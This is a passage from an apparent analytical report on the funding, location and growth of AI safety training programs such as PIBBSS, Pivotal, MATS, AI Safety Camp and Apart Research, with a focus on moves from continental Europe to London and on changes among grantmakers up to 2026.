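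Fellows seem to form more connections when they spend time together in person. CHERI and two similar programs, at Stanford and in Cambridge, jointly surveyed their fellows in 2022. Fully remote fellows felt comfortable asking about four others in their program for a career favor, compared with about ten for those who had spent some or all of the time together. A week or so in person seemed to bring most of the benefit. The survey supports bringing a cohort together, but not in any particular city. London should have the advantage in contacts outside the program, which the survey didn't cover.

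### PIBBSS leaves Prague

Going to Prague was optional for PIBBSS fellows in 2022 but central to the program in 2023. The 2023 fellows worked remotely for the first half of the summer and then moved into Fixed Point for six weeks. PIBBSS paid for their housing and desks.

The organizers, Nora and Dusan, believed that bringing everyone together had significantly improved the fellows' research and their motivation to work on AI risk. One fellow wrote most of a paper of more than 70 pages during the stay. A mentor who visited for a week would have liked to stay longer. The organizers mentioned no problem with the city.

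The whole 2024 fellowship, from June to September, took place at LISA. PIBBSS said it made the change for practical advantages and more contact with the wider AI safety community. Fellows liked having meals provided and being around many people working hard on interesting problems. PIBBSS had also hired a program director, Clem von Stengel, who used the location to organize regular events with researchers from LISA and elsewhere in London.

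PIBBSS reviewed all three summers publicly:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 20 | 18 | 12, one of them part-time |
| Mentors | 14 | 11 | At least 9 |
| Place | Wherever fellows lived, with an optional stay in Prague | Remote, then six weeks in Prague | Three months in London |
| Retreats | Two | Two | One, at the start |
| Mentors' opinions | 8 of 10 found it at least as good a use of their time as the alternative | Generally a good use of time; no figures | 8 of 9 were at least somewhat likely to mentor again |

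The London cohort was a third smaller than the 2023 cohort. PIBBSS also dropped the closing retreat to save money and later regretted it, because a clear ending mattered more than the organizers had expected. Fellows spent about twice as long together as they had in Prague, yet the review lists cohesion within the group as something to improve. The missing retreat may be one reason, and another may be that a busy office gives people more company outside their program.

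### What the reviews can't show

The reviews are useful for learning how the fellowship worked, but they can't settle whether London was better than Prague.

PIBBSS's organizers thought the research got better each year, but several things changed at once, and any of them could have contributed. In 2023 the program added progress reports and a public symposium, which drew about 170 visitors, and its fellows had on average about three more years of research experience than the 2022 fellows. In 2024 the fellows were more senior again, and there was a dedicated program director.

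PIBBSS also asked mentors different questions in 2022 and 2024, so the results can't be compared directly. In 2022, it asked how the program compared with other uses of their time. Of the 10 mentors who answered, 8 said it was at least as good, including 6 who said it was strictly better. In 2024, 6 of 8 mentors rated the outcome of their project at 7 out of 10 or higher. Four of the 14 mentors in 2022 didn't answer. If all four had been disappointed, the share who found the program at least as good a use of their time would have fallen from 80% to 57%.

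Most fellows knew only one location. One London fellow said LISA was definitely better than working from home or from an office outside AI alignment. That comparison doesn't cover Fixed Point, where fellows also worked alongside others in the field. The fellow who wrote the long paper in Prague praised Fixed Point in similar terms.

Pivotal's ratings have the same weakness. The 15 fellows in its first London cohort gave the program 9.17 out of 10 for overall value and 9.33 for how likely they were to recommend it (Pivotal, 2024). In 2026 the ratings were 8.8 for quality and 9.1 for recommendation. But the 2022 joint survey had already found that fellows greatly enjoyed all three programs, including CHERI's mostly remote one. People who win a scarce, paid summer place tend to be happy with it wherever it is. Häberli, Tilman and colleagues (2026) themselves warned in *Pivotal Research Fellowship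 applications are open (deadline May 3)* that satisfaction scores are easy to game and don't measure the impact of research.

A better test would compare what similar fellows were doing two or three years later, allowing for how much harder it had become to get in. Neither program has published such a comparison.

### Both programs by 2026

Most of the later editions also took place in London, though PIBBSS has since added one in South Africa. The table lists the editions whose location is known.

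| Dates | Program | Place |
|---|---|---|
| June–September 2024 | PIBBSS fellowship | LISA |
| July–August 2024 | Pivotal, fourth cohort | LISA |
| February–April 2025 | Pivotal, fifth cohort | LISA |
| June–August 2025 | Pivotal, sixth cohort | LISA |
| January–February 2026 | PIBBSS research residency | LISA |
| February–April 2026 | Pivotal, seventh cohort | LISA |
| June–September 2026 | PIBBSS fellowship | London |
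| June–August 2026 | Pivotal, eighth cohort | LISA |
| August–October 2026 | Pivotal biodefense fellowship | LISA |
| November 2026–February 2027 | PIBBSS winter fellowship | Cape Town |

As Pivotal grew, it changed its selection process so that, from summer 2025, applicants applied to particular mentors whose research interested them. Pivotal (2025) expected this to produce better-defined projects from the start. Support after the nine weeks also became a larger part of the program. Harvard career services (2025) reported that 70% of applicants in the then-latest cohort received an extension, and Häberli and colleagues gave about 90% for the next one. In 2026 Pivotal added a separate fellowship on defenses against biological threats, for at least 20 people.

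PIBBSS also renamed itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but kept the old name for the fellowship. PrincInt advertised a remote operations job for early 2026 that was open only to people living in the United States or Canada, and it was also recruiting postdoctoral researchers for Toronto, so the organization itself had not simply moved to London. The six-week London residency, for people using mathematics to study AI alignment, was meant to help participants find funding to continue afterward, according to PIBBSS (2025).

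PIBBSS (2026) planned the Cape Town fellowship for about 20 fellows, with a retreat at each end, a shared office and regular talks. This plan resembles the 2023 season in Prague more than the 2024 one in London. PIBBSS evidently still thought it could run a good fellowship far from an established hub like LISA, so its departure from Prague doesn't prove that it had decided smaller places were unsuitable.

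In 2024, Pivotal said it was considering projects outside the main hubs because it saw real value in diversification. No such project in continental Europe is publicly known.

### The case for staying

The reader who questioned Pivotal about the move saw advantages in London, but thought the fellowship would be harder to tell apart from ERA and MATS and would be leaving a neglected region for one that already had several programs. Pivotal largely agreed with these pros and cons but gave more weight to the network.

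How much the region lost depends on whether the people who would have gone to Geneva can go to London instead. A student from Zurich could attend a London fellowship that pays for travel and housing, though not a weekly discussion group there. But the student has to hear about the fellowship and be accepted. CHERI advertised in Swiss university newsletters, and most of its applicants who were new to research on existential risks found it that way. It deliberately accepted some of these newcomers because it expected a summer of research to change their plans more than those of people already committed to the field.

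CHERI was also easier to get into. In 2022 it had about 80 applications for 21 places, so it accepted roughly one in four applicants. Pivotal usually accepted about 3% in 2026. Stricter selection probably gives Pivotal stronger fellows, but it leaves less room for a promising Swiss student with no record in the field. The two formats serve somewhat different people, and nobody has shown which produces more good researchers for the money.

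The Prague organizers had a different answer to Pivotal's worry about seasons. They didn't expect most visitors to stay. People could spend a few months around others in a hub, then return to wherever they preferred to live, and other cities could hold seasons at other times of the year. The organizers also thought Prague suited people who found the competition for attention in larger hubs distracting. On this view, low retention isn't a failure, but the building still needs funding for the other nine months of the year.

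The choice between cities was based on little systematic evidence. One reader of the Prague announcement asked whether anybody had compared possible hubs, and nobody in the discussion offered a comparison. Another reader counted more than 30 people working full-time on effective altruism in Berlin, more than the organizers had claimed for Prague.

A loss of diversity of thought is harder to measure, but PIBBSS's experience gives some reason to take the risk seriously. In the fellowship's first London year, more of the projects dealt with current machine-learning systems, and PIBBSS said afterward that it wanted a better balance of research directions, which it considered its usual strength. Three months in an office full of AI safety researchers could have drawn fellows toward their neighbors' topics. The shift could also reflect PIBBSS's own choices, since it selected the fellows and mentors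 and had begun to favor more concrete research in the second half of 2023, before the move. LISA's founders also recognized the risk, and Fox and colleagues planned to guard against groupthink by supporting many different lines of research.

### Costs and visas

Prague is cheaper than London, but it is hard to say how much this affected a fellowship's budget. The best comparison comes from PIBBSS's 2026 offers, although it involves Cape Town rather than Prague. Fellows in London were to receive $4,000 a month plus housing support. Those in Cape Town were to receive $3,000 a month, with accommodation, workday meals and a return flight included. For 20 fellows over three months, the difference in stipends alone is $60,000.

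CHERI gave up less by moving, since Geneva is also one of Europe's most expensive cities. CHERI had provided free accommodation. By 2026, Pivotal instead offered fellows who didn't already live in London £2,000 toward housing, or about £220 a week, on top of a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000.

Visas are the clearer disadvantage for continental Europeans. EU citizens can work in the Czech Republic without a permit, and in Switzerland for up to three months after only notifying the authorities. Since Britain left the European Union, EU citizens have generally needed permission to work in Britain. The Prague organizers also said that citizens of many other countries could come and work independently for three months without a visa. That claim was probably too broad, because permission to visit doesn't always include permission to work.

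A program willing to do the paperwork can deal with visa requirements. The research organization GovAI sponsors three-month temporary work visas for its summer fellowship in London, according to Opportunities for Everyone's *Applications are now open for the Fully Funded GovAI Summer Fellowship 2026*. LISA's founders considered British immigration rules an advantage, but they were comparing them with American ones.

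### Whether funders asked for the moves

No funder is publicly known to have asked either program to leave the continent, but organizers rarely publish their conversations with funders, so such a request could have stayed private. The reader who asked Pivotal for its reasons offered to drop the question if it preferred not to share them. Pivotal answered anyway and didn't mention money.

A loss of funding alone doesn't explain the moves. Open Philanthropy paid for CHERI's last summer in Geneva and then gave more for the first one in London. PIBBSS was short of money in 2024, as the canceled retreat shows, but it could still afford three months in an expensive city, and its largest known grants came the following year. The growth in funding doesn't show that funders wanted the moves, either. They may have liked the location or the fellows' work, or had more to spend on AI safety by then.

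Open Philanthropy would be the obvious candidate for such a request because it also supported the office. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) records a grant of about $1.65 million in March 2025, but both fellowships had already moved by then, so the grant can't have attracted them. Two other grants provided $237,000 for general support and about $821,000 over two years for the coworking space, the latter recorded in Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI*.

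But PIBBSS didn't name Open Philanthropy among the funders it thanked for the 2024 fellowship, who included the SFF, the LTFF, the Foresight Institute and a funder of research on cooperative AI. The list may be incomplete, but it gives no sign that PIBBSS's first summer in London depended on Open Philanthropy, the office's main known funder.

LISA also overlapped with PIBBSS's donors, though less. Ryan Kidd, who supported PIBBSS through Manifund, was on LISA's founding team. But the grant was only about 2% of PIBBSS's smallest proposed budget, probably too little to determine where the fellowship took place.

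Funders could have influenced the choice without asking the programs to move. When donors help pay for a large office, programs can get desks, meals and company there without arranging each separately. The coworking space that Open Philanthropy supported in Zurich received far less money, and a small community could not offer fellows the same range of people. The organizers most likely chose London themselves, partly because LISA offered things that would have been difficult to build in Geneva or Prague for one summer a year.

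## Larger programs and fewer small grantmakers

A funder can expand AI safety training by paying for many small programs or by helping a few programs grow. Helping a few grow takes far less staff time. If every application took 20 hours to review, one $1.5 million grant would take 20 hours, while thirty $50,000 grants would take 600, or 15 weeks of full-time work. In practice reviewers spend less time on small requests, but Ozzie Gooen's estimates for the LTFF suggest that small grants still take much more review time per dollar.

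Funders have other reasons to prefer large programs. A program with thousands of applicants can be more selective. Experienced mentors are scarce, and a new program may draw them away from an existing one. A funder also has to trust the people in charge, and its staff can get to know one management team better than thirty. Every grant to an individual or a foreign group needs its own legal checks.

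The drawback of larger programs is that a few people's taste in mentors and applicants shapes much of the field, and one badly run program affects many more participants. New ideas also tend to start small. A first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot runs, according to EA Funds, yet many institutional funders don't make grants of that size. Lightspeed Grants pointed out in 2023 that slow decisions make small experiments much more burdensome, because each application can bring weeks or months of uncertainty. Donors can prolong this if each waits to see whether another will pay first.

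### The growth of MATS

MATS is a mentored research program based mainly in Berkeley, California. MATS's *Summer 2022* describes its first full-scale program, in which 31 fellows and 7 mentors worked online for five weeks and then in Berkeley for eight. MATS's *Summer 2026* announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors. PIBBSS, which also started in summer 2022 at a similar size, planned for about 20 fellows in Cape Town in 2026.

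| Date | Size or funding |
|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 fellows and 7 mentors |
| November 2022 | $1.54 million from Open Philanthropy for the third cohort |
| 2023 | $1.24 million from Open Philanthropy for the fourth cohort, plus a separate grant through BERI |
| 2024 | $6.2 million in cash donations, about 65% from Open Philanthropy |
| 2025 | 100 fellows twice a year; $20.9 million in cash donations, about 96% from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures |
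| Summer 2026 | 120 fellows and 100 mentors |
| Autumn 2026 | First autumn cohort, as MATS moves to three fellowships a year |

The totals for 2024 and 2025 are sums of the donations listed in MATS's *Financial Transparency*, so they show money received, which can differ from spending. Most of the 2025 total was still probably meant for about a year's work, because the largest payment, $11.8 million in July, is almost exactly half of a two-year, $23.6 million grant that Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support* records for May 2025.

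Open Philanthropy's early grants for MATS went through AI Safety Support, an Australian organization whose advice project later ran out of money. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program* lists $1.54 million for the third cohort. The grants date from November 2022, the month FTX failed and Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments.

Alumni outcomes help explain the growth. While raising money for 2026, Ryan Kidd of MATS reported that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni worked on AI safety and that 10% had founded an organization or team in the field. The figures are impressive, but MATS selects strong applicants, many of whom might have entered the field without it.

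MATS also takes much of the work off its mentors. Mentors meet each fellow for at least an hour a week, while a research management team tracks progress and helps with problems, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*. A small program that wants the same mentors would struggle to offer them as much help. MATS has been recruiting mentors faster than fellows, going from about one mentor for every four fellows in 2022 to almost one per fellow in 2026.

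Europeans can apply to MATS, which has offered places in London as well as Berkeley. In 2025 it provided visas for Berkeley but no visa support for London, so a European without the right to work in Britain could find it harder to attend in London than in Berkeley.

### Student groups move to Kairos

By August 2025 Open Philanthropy had closed its funding program for university groups and handed most AI safety groups to Kairos, a field-building organization founded in mid-2024. Open Philanthropy said it generally wanted to move its small grants programs elsewhere when it could. It had already passed its funding of effective altruism groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), but before Kairos it had seen no clear candidate to take over the AI safety groups. It thought Kairos had a strong team and could give student organizers more active support, and it still considered the organizers'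 work extremely valuable.

Kairos's *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* describes the replacement, which combined Open Philanthropy's fellowship for student organizers with Kairos's own support program. Student organizers could now get money and mentorship from the same program. Kairos's staff took over the time-consuming reviews.

Kairos later reported that Pathfinder had grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100. Some of that growth presumably came from taking over groups that Open Philanthropy had funded. Kairos had also adopted SPAR, a remote research program that pairs newcomers with mentors. SPAR had 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos expected to accept well over 500 participants in the latest round.

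Kairos was still running all this with three employees in January 2026. In the second half of the year, it announced $50 million from Open Philanthropy for two years. By then it had grown to 12 staff and was aiming for 18. The LTFF, by comparison, gave away just under $35 million in its whole existence.

This centralization can bring in more money for small groups. But an organizer whom Kairos turns down can no longer count on Open Philanthropy's program as an alternative. Pathfinder is for student groups, so it doesn't replace funding for a summer fellowship. Kairos plans to pay regional organizers who each support several groups, which could help in Europe. Its own staff work remotely but are concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area.

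### Whether MATS could replace AI Safety Camp

One critic thought MATS now attracted stronger applicants than AI Safety Camp. Linsefors replied that the camp wasn't trying to do what MATS did, and that after MATS had chosen the best people and mentors it could find, dozens of people willing to mentor and hundreds worth mentoring were still left.

Linsefors also distinguished mentors, who have to guide someone's development as a researcher, from the camp's project leaders, who mainly had to propose a project, write a plan and work on it with their team. Less experienced people could lead a project. Bushnaq likewise thought MATS was far too small to meet the field's needs and that the camp's new structure might work on a larger scale.

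Some of the camp's participants later got into MATS. Linsefors took this as proof that the camp could support people whose talent MATS didn't yet recognize. This is reasonable evidence, but MATS might eventually have accepted some of them even without the camp.

Hobbhahn, who attended both, thought MATS had more impact overall but estimated that the camp was about 50 times cheaper. Hobbhahn made this estimate quickly and said no additional research supported it.

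Later figures make it look plausible that MATS is about 50 times as expensive per participant as the camp. If MATS had 200 fellows in 2025, it received about $104,000 in donations for each. The camp's organizers put the cost of a normal edition at $313,000, or about $2,100 for each of 150 participants. With the camp's minimal budget of $58,000, the ratio is about 270. But MATS fellows work full-time, and some continue for six months or more, while the camp is part-time and online.

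The difference shrinks if the aim is to produce researchers. If 80% of those MATS fellows go on to work in AI safety, the same share as among its earlier alumni, the cost is about $130,000 for each person who does. Arb Research estimates $12,000 to $30,000 for the camp, which makes it only 4 to 11 times cheaper. MATS could still be better value if its alumni do much more valuable research.

MATS and the camp mostly complement each other for participants, since people who can't commit full-time can still join the camp. Both have contributed to some of the same people's careers. An announcement for MATS quotes Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, as saying that Apollo almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS, but both of Apollo's co-founders had also attended the camp.

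The programs compete for funding because the same few grantmakers have to decide where another dollar does the most good. SPAR may now be the camp's closer rival, since it is also remote and is using Kairos's new money to hire research managers to help less experienced mentors. The argument that larger programs can't accommodate enough beginners is weaker now than it was in 2024.

### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

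On August 11, 2026, EA Funds announced that the LTFF was closing. Since 2017 the fund had made more than 820 grants, averaging about $42,000, including the first grants to CHERI and PIBBSS. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, gave the reasons in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, but noted that the other managers might not agree with all of them.

When the fund started, few other funders made grants for AI safety. By 2026, several had large programs for technical research, policy, field-building and people changing careers. The managers also had other work they thought would do more good. Oliver Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform through which several donors can fund projects together.

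Parikh also doubted that full-time grantmaking suited the managers. The LTFF had relied on people who spent most of their time running organizations or doing research, because Parikh thought this work taught them to spot good ideas others had overlooked. Parikh acknowledged that dedicated staff help when there are many small grants to work through, but thought that giving away billions of dollars was limited more by good judgment than by hours of evaluation.

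The last reason was legal and reputational risk. Caleb, Zach and Oscar had announced in *EA Funds and CEA are merging* that EA Funds planned to merge with CEA in July 2025. Some of the grants that most excited Parikh were to individuals, for-profit companies or projects close to political advocacy. These took a disproportionate amount of time and created risks for CEA, and Parikh had begun to avoid considering some grants as a result. Parikh thought CEA's caution was reasonable but didn't want to work within it.

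The fund still had roughly $3.7 million, so a shortage of money was not among the reasons. The managers decided to give about $2.8 million to longtermist projects and people who had already applied, mainly through Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million or so was to start the Transformative AI Fund, a new fund at EA Funds led full-time by Lowe Lundin. Parikh didn't want to give the new fund the LTFF's name because the LTFF's reputation rested on the judgment of particular people, and the new team had yet to earn its own.

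The new fund plans to make grants typically between $10,000 and $150,000, with few above $300,000 (EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*). Anyone can apply at any time. The fund accepts field-building projects, but its founders think the field already has many fellowships and courses and needs more new organizations. The fund therefore suits someone starting a program in Prague better than it suits AI Safety Camp, which had already reached its twelfth edition. Existing organizations can still apply for new projects.

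Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, another option for small donors, closed around the same time because Longview wanted to concentrate on advising major donors. It had granted more than $3.5 million since 2022. Giving What We Can, which helps people choose where to donate, had relied on these two funds to allocate money for reducing catastrophic risks. It reported in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that only one of eight possible replacements was ready for evaluation in 2026, and that one worked on nuclear weapons. Giving What We Can may therefore hold much of the money donated from October 2026 until 2027.

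### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round. Evaluators rank projects, and donors can follow one or more evaluators or choose projects themselves. If two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away.

The tentative list of donors included Jaan Tallinn, who would give $10 million if others gave at least as much, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, at about $5 million. The LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund planned to contribute around $2 million each. About 62% of the listed money thus still came from Tallinn and Moskovitz, the two people whose fortunes had supported the European programs in 2023.

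But the way to get that money changed. Nobody can veto a project, so applicants need to convince only one donor or evaluator. This could help AI Safety Camp, because although one evaluator, Habryka, recommended against an earlier grant to it, another, Zvi Mowshowitz, has recommended it to donors. An applicant without such a supporter has to find one among evaluators who can ignore any application outside their expertise, whereas a screening team reads every application.

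The platform also doesn't remove the economic disadvantage of small grants. Evaluators receive 2% of the money donors give on their advice. Someone responsible for $2 million therefore earns $40,000, whether the money goes to two programs or forty. At 20 hours per review, reviewing forty programs would take 800 hours. Lightcone Commons suggests a minimum of 20 to 30 hours per quarterly round after an initial 40 to 50, so evaluators can investigate only a few applications in depth.

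The same problem exists at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which planned to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026, according to Shapira's *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*. Mowshowitz, who evaluated applications for the fund in 2024 and 2025, spent well over the required hours but still couldn't seriously investigate every promising one. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz described relying heavily on rules of thumb. Evaluators with so little time are likely to favor projects they already know or that a trusted colleague recommends.

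### What this means for European applicants

Small European programs can apply to the new funders. Lightcone Commons accepts individuals and organizations from almost anywhere, though payments outside the United States can take longer. It can act as fiscal sponsor for individuals doing charitable work, and its application has only four required sections. Applicants who had given the LTFF permission to share their proposals didn't have to start again.

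Timing could still be a problem. People who applied by August 23 were due to hear around October 23 and receive money within another month. Unless someone with a budget for quick grants helped them sooner, those who missed the deadline would wait until about January 23, 2027, which is early enough for a summer program but too late for one that starts in January. When a reader objected to waits of up to five months, Habryka said later rounds would take about two months on average and that he hoped to make them monthly. The Transformative AI Fund also warned that its answers would be slower in its first few months.

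Two funding calls in 2026 suited some Europeans, but neither was a general fund for summer fellowships. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer, including projects to grow the field. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offered grants, office space and computing power at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin.

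In 2025 and 2026, Pivotal and PIBBSS expanded after moving their fellowships to London, while AI Safety Camp was still asking small donors for money.

Apart Research, the Danish organization on the FTX Future Fund's list of grants, warned that its funding would run out in June 2025. It raised $135,000 on Manifund, including $100,000 from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Gavin Leech, who gave $5,000, compared Apart with four other organizations that introduce people to the field, including AI Safety Camp, and said three of them also struggled to get institutional funding.

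Such difficulties weren't limited to European training programs. Arkose, which helped experienced machine-learning professionals move into AI safety, closed in 2025 after applying to every major funder of this kind of work. Most funders gave little or no explanation for their refusals. Arkose had spoken with 311 people, and 78% of those who gave feedback said the first call had sped up their involvement. Its closure suggests that being small and outside funders' main priorities may be a bigger obstacle than being in Europe.

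The LTFF closed too late to explain any of these difficulties in 2025. Whether its closure hurts European programs from now on depends partly on how much of the expected new money reaches small organizations. Parikh reported interest in how to give away billions of dollars from AI company employees, and Anthropic has since gone public, which should let more of its staff sell shares. Yet in November 2026, *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) still described grassroots advocacy groups as very underfunded compared with the rest of the field. Those groups do different work from training programs, but their situation shows that total funding can grow while small organizations remain underfunded.

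The new money is also vulnerable to a single shock, much as crypto fortunes were in 2022. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked what would happen if the leading AI companies lost around 80% of their value within two years. Chen suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz, like the companies' employees, were heavily exposed to AI. One commenter put the chance of such a crash at 10% or higher. Another thought funding might matter less in a crash because AI progress would probably slow down too, though a program halfway through its summer would still have to pay stipends.

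## European programs that continued, and how they were paid for

Some European programs that relied on the same funders as the Swiss and Prague fellowships survived the same funding shortage. Any problem they shared with the programs that closed can't have been enough on its own to end a program. None of them is known to have found a large source of money beyond the usual funders. They mostly got by on cheap formats, and some shrank or skipped a year.

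### A four-day summer school

Every Human-aligned AI Summer School in Prague since 2022 has lasted four days. That year the LTFF gave $110,000 for 150 participants, or about $733 each, according to Longterm Wiki's *Organize the third Human-Aligned AI Summer School*. The same summer, the fund spent about $24,000 per fellow on the first PIBBSS fellowship. The school may have had other income, but even if it cost twice the grant, the money for one PIBBSS fellow would have paid for 16 participants.

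A short event can also skip a year more easily because it has no building or full-time team to maintain. The Human-Aligned AI Summer School held its fourth edition in July 2024, so it must have skipped 2023. The organizers are not known to have explained the gap. They announced a fifth edition for July 2025 and a sixth for July 13 to 16, 2026.

The school didn't depend on one administrator, either. The Czech Association for Effective Altruism received the 2022 grant, and Epistea received the grant for the fifth edition.

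The Human-Aligned AI Summer School teaches approaches to AI alignment through four days of lectures, workshops and discussions, and expects participants to understand machine learning already. They can't do much research in that time. The school can help a doctoral student choose a research question, but the student then needs a university or a longer program to work on it.

In late June 2025, a month before its fifth edition, the Human-Aligned AI Summer School still had room for more people and some extra money to support them, so money doesn't seem to have been the main constraint that year. The offer of support suggests that participants normally paid at least some of their own costs.

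The school's format made it cheap to run, but it still depended on outside funding, and the LTFF is its only publicly known funder. The sixth edition was due to take place about a month before the fund announced its closure. The fund no longer accepts applications, so the next edition will need another source of funding.

### Epistea's grants and fees

Epistea had no institutional funding in May 2023 but was still receiving grants in 2025. Its Prague season had apparently lapsed by then, but it could keep providing administration for other people's projects.

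Epistea's largest known grants were for a conference, the 2025 ILIAD Odyssey, which covered theoretical research on AI alignment. Good Ventures lists $200,000 from Open Philanthropy, and Longterm Wiki's *Epistea — AI Safety Conference* puts the total at $326,630 in two grants. This was more than Tallinn's general support in 2023, but it was for one event.

Epistea was also the receiving charity for a project called Live Theory. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Live Theory* records $128,000 in support from the SFF in 2025, including $70,000 in matching money.

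Epistea's fees are not public, but they may have been small if they were similar to another sponsor's. In 2025 Apart Research budgeted $47,600, about 5% of its $954,800 total, for its fiscal sponsor, Ashgro, which JJ Hepburn started after AI Safety Support. At the same rate, Epistea would have earned $6,400 from Live Theory's grant and about $16,300 from the conference grants.

Apart budgeted an average of $86,400 per full-time employee. A fiscal sponsor charging 5% would need to handle about $1.7 million in grants a year to pay one person that much. Epistea may pay lower salaries, and it can charge separately for organizing events, but in 2023 it would have had trouble supporting its four full-time staff on sponsorship fees alone.

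Fees are valuable mainly because the organization can usually choose how to spend them. ALTER, an Israeli organization, had grants from Open Philanthropy and two SFF grantmakers that it could use only for AI policy. Its income from contracts and overhead, some of it from work for the research institute RAND and the British research agency ARIA, was unrestricted, so it could also pursue other projects. Staff have to spend time on other organizations' work to earn such income, and it stops if clients lose their grants or leave.

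### Paying for desks at Fixed Point

In 2023 Epistea tried to have the users of Fixed Point, its house in Prague, pay a larger share of the building's costs. It based the price of 880 euros a month on the house's running costs. Members got lunches, snacks, access to meeting rooms, and a desk they could use at any hour. Epistea offered discounts case by case, particularly to students and people with unstable incomes, and could bill a member's employer. It was still looking for a long-term funder to help pay for these discounts and improve the building.

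Fixed Point's price was high for Prague. In 2023 it cost nearly four times as much as a fixed desk at Impact Hub, a commercial coworking company, did in 2026 (5,700 crowns a month before tax, or roughly 235 euros). Lunches may explain a couple of hundred euros of the difference. People had to find the rest worth paying for the company of the others there and for the building, which had a gym, a garden and large common rooms.

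A researcher who joined the 2022 season and later worked from many places called Fixed Point the best office they had been to. But a season attracts people who will soon leave, so it doesn't supply the members a coworking space needs through the winter.

If all 50 desks had been full at the normal price, the house would have earned 44,000 euros a month. Epistea didn't say how many members its calculation assumed. If covering costs took 50 full-paying members, having only 25 would have left a gap of 22,000 euros a month. If it took only 25, more members or a donor would have had to make up for every discount.

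In 2023, PIBBSS paid Epistea for 18 fellows to use the house for six weeks, which would have cost roughly 22,000 euros at the normal price. PIBBSS then moved its next fellowship to London, so Epistea could no longer count on that summer income but still had to pay for the building's rent and maintenance.

The last known plans for Fixed Point are for autumn 2023. Epistea is not known to have published membership numbers or accounts, or to have announced that the house closed. It is unclear whether the paid model failed, the team gave up the house for another reason, or the house quietly kept going. The attempt shows that paid membership is hard to combine with helping people who can't afford it.

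Some of the membership fees probably came indirectly from the same funders, because PIBBSS paid for desks out of its grants and other members could ask their employers to pay.

### Apart Research's online programs

Apart Research started in Denmark with help from an FTX grant and avoided the cost of a building by working mostly online. Anyone can join its weekend hackathons, called sprints. Promising teams then get four to six weeks of help with a research proposal, and the best continue in a part-time fellowship of several months, where they aim to publish a paper. Participants don't have to move or leave their jobs.

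In late 2025 Apart Research estimated that $12,500 would pay for another hackathon with more than 300 participants, or at most $42 per participant. Helping one person develop a proposal cost about $1,000, and supporting one fellow cost about $5,000. These figures came from a fundraising appeal, but they are averages from recent groups and include staff time.

Although Apart is an online organization, salaries for eight full-time positions made up $691,200 of its 2025 budget, or about 72%. It had raised around $680,000 the previous year, so it needed 40% more to carry out its plans, and its existing funds would last only until June.

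Its appeal set out what different amounts would buy:

| Amount | Expected result |
|---|---|
| $120,000 | Keep the organization alive, but cut staff and all programs |
| $238,700 | Three months of research and events |
| $477,400 | Continue to the end of 2025 |
| $954,800 | Continue for a full year |

Apart raised $135,000 on Manifund, just above the minimum. It also collected donations on its own website and must have found more money somewhere, because it ran five more hackathons by late November. It survived partly by shrinking, and by then had about four full-time staff, half the number in its budget.

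During the fundraiser, Apart Research also announced that co-founder Esben Kran had become chairman and would serve as interim chief executive while the board looked for a successor. Kran was also building a for-profit sister organization. Jaime Raldúa, previously an engineer at Apart, later became chief executive. Having someone experienced on staff probably made the handover easier than it would have been at AI Safety Support, where nobody was available to replace Hepburn.

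### How a program with many funders nearly ran out of money

Apart Research had more sources of support than most programs of its kind. In the year before the appeal, it received money from the SFF, Open Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Earlier funders included the LTFF, the Foresight Institute and the blog Astral Codex Ten's grants program. Companies and other partners also sponsored events.

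These funders protected Apart less than their number suggests, because many paid only for particular research projects. An organization can't simply use a grant for one technical question to pay the person who organizes hackathons. One of Apart's leaders wrote that project funding was fairly easy to get. Apart depended mostly on Open Philanthropy, the LTFF and the SFF to fund the organization as a whole and its work with newcomers.

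By Apart's account, it expected the LTFF to renew its support because it had done better than promised with the previous grant. The fund's evaluator rated Apart's application second among those they handled, but the fund was short of money and the request was too large. Other funders were slow to answer, and Open Philanthropy gave less than Apart had hoped. The LTFF is not known to have given its own account. If Apart's account is right, this refusal was more clearly about money than the LTFF's refusal of AI Safety Camp, whose projects the evaluator had found weak.

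The same leader thought Apart had been wrong to plan its growth on the assumption that its income would keep rising as it had from 2022 to 2024, and that it might have done better to stay at its mid-2024 size for longer. The leader also thought Apart had known too little about its funders' finances and had wrongly treated good results as a promise of future grants.

Working remotely had added to the problem. The leader wished the team had spent more time in San Francisco and London, where it could have answered funders' doubts before they decided. A program can save money by staying out of expensive hubs, but funders who rarely meet its staff may know it less well.

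### Apart's recovery in 2026

By October 2026 Apart had a team of eight, according to Apart Research's *About* page, and its sprints had attracted more than 8,700 participants in total, up from just over 5,000 a year earlier. Apart had also set up a research division to study how advanced AI might manipulate people.

Only two of the eight people had titles directly related to the sprints or fellowships. Most of the others were research scientists or engineers. Apart had described research money as easier to raise, so the new division may have helped pay for its recovery. The division may also just reflect what the new leadership wanted to do. Apart survived, but it was less purely a training program than before.

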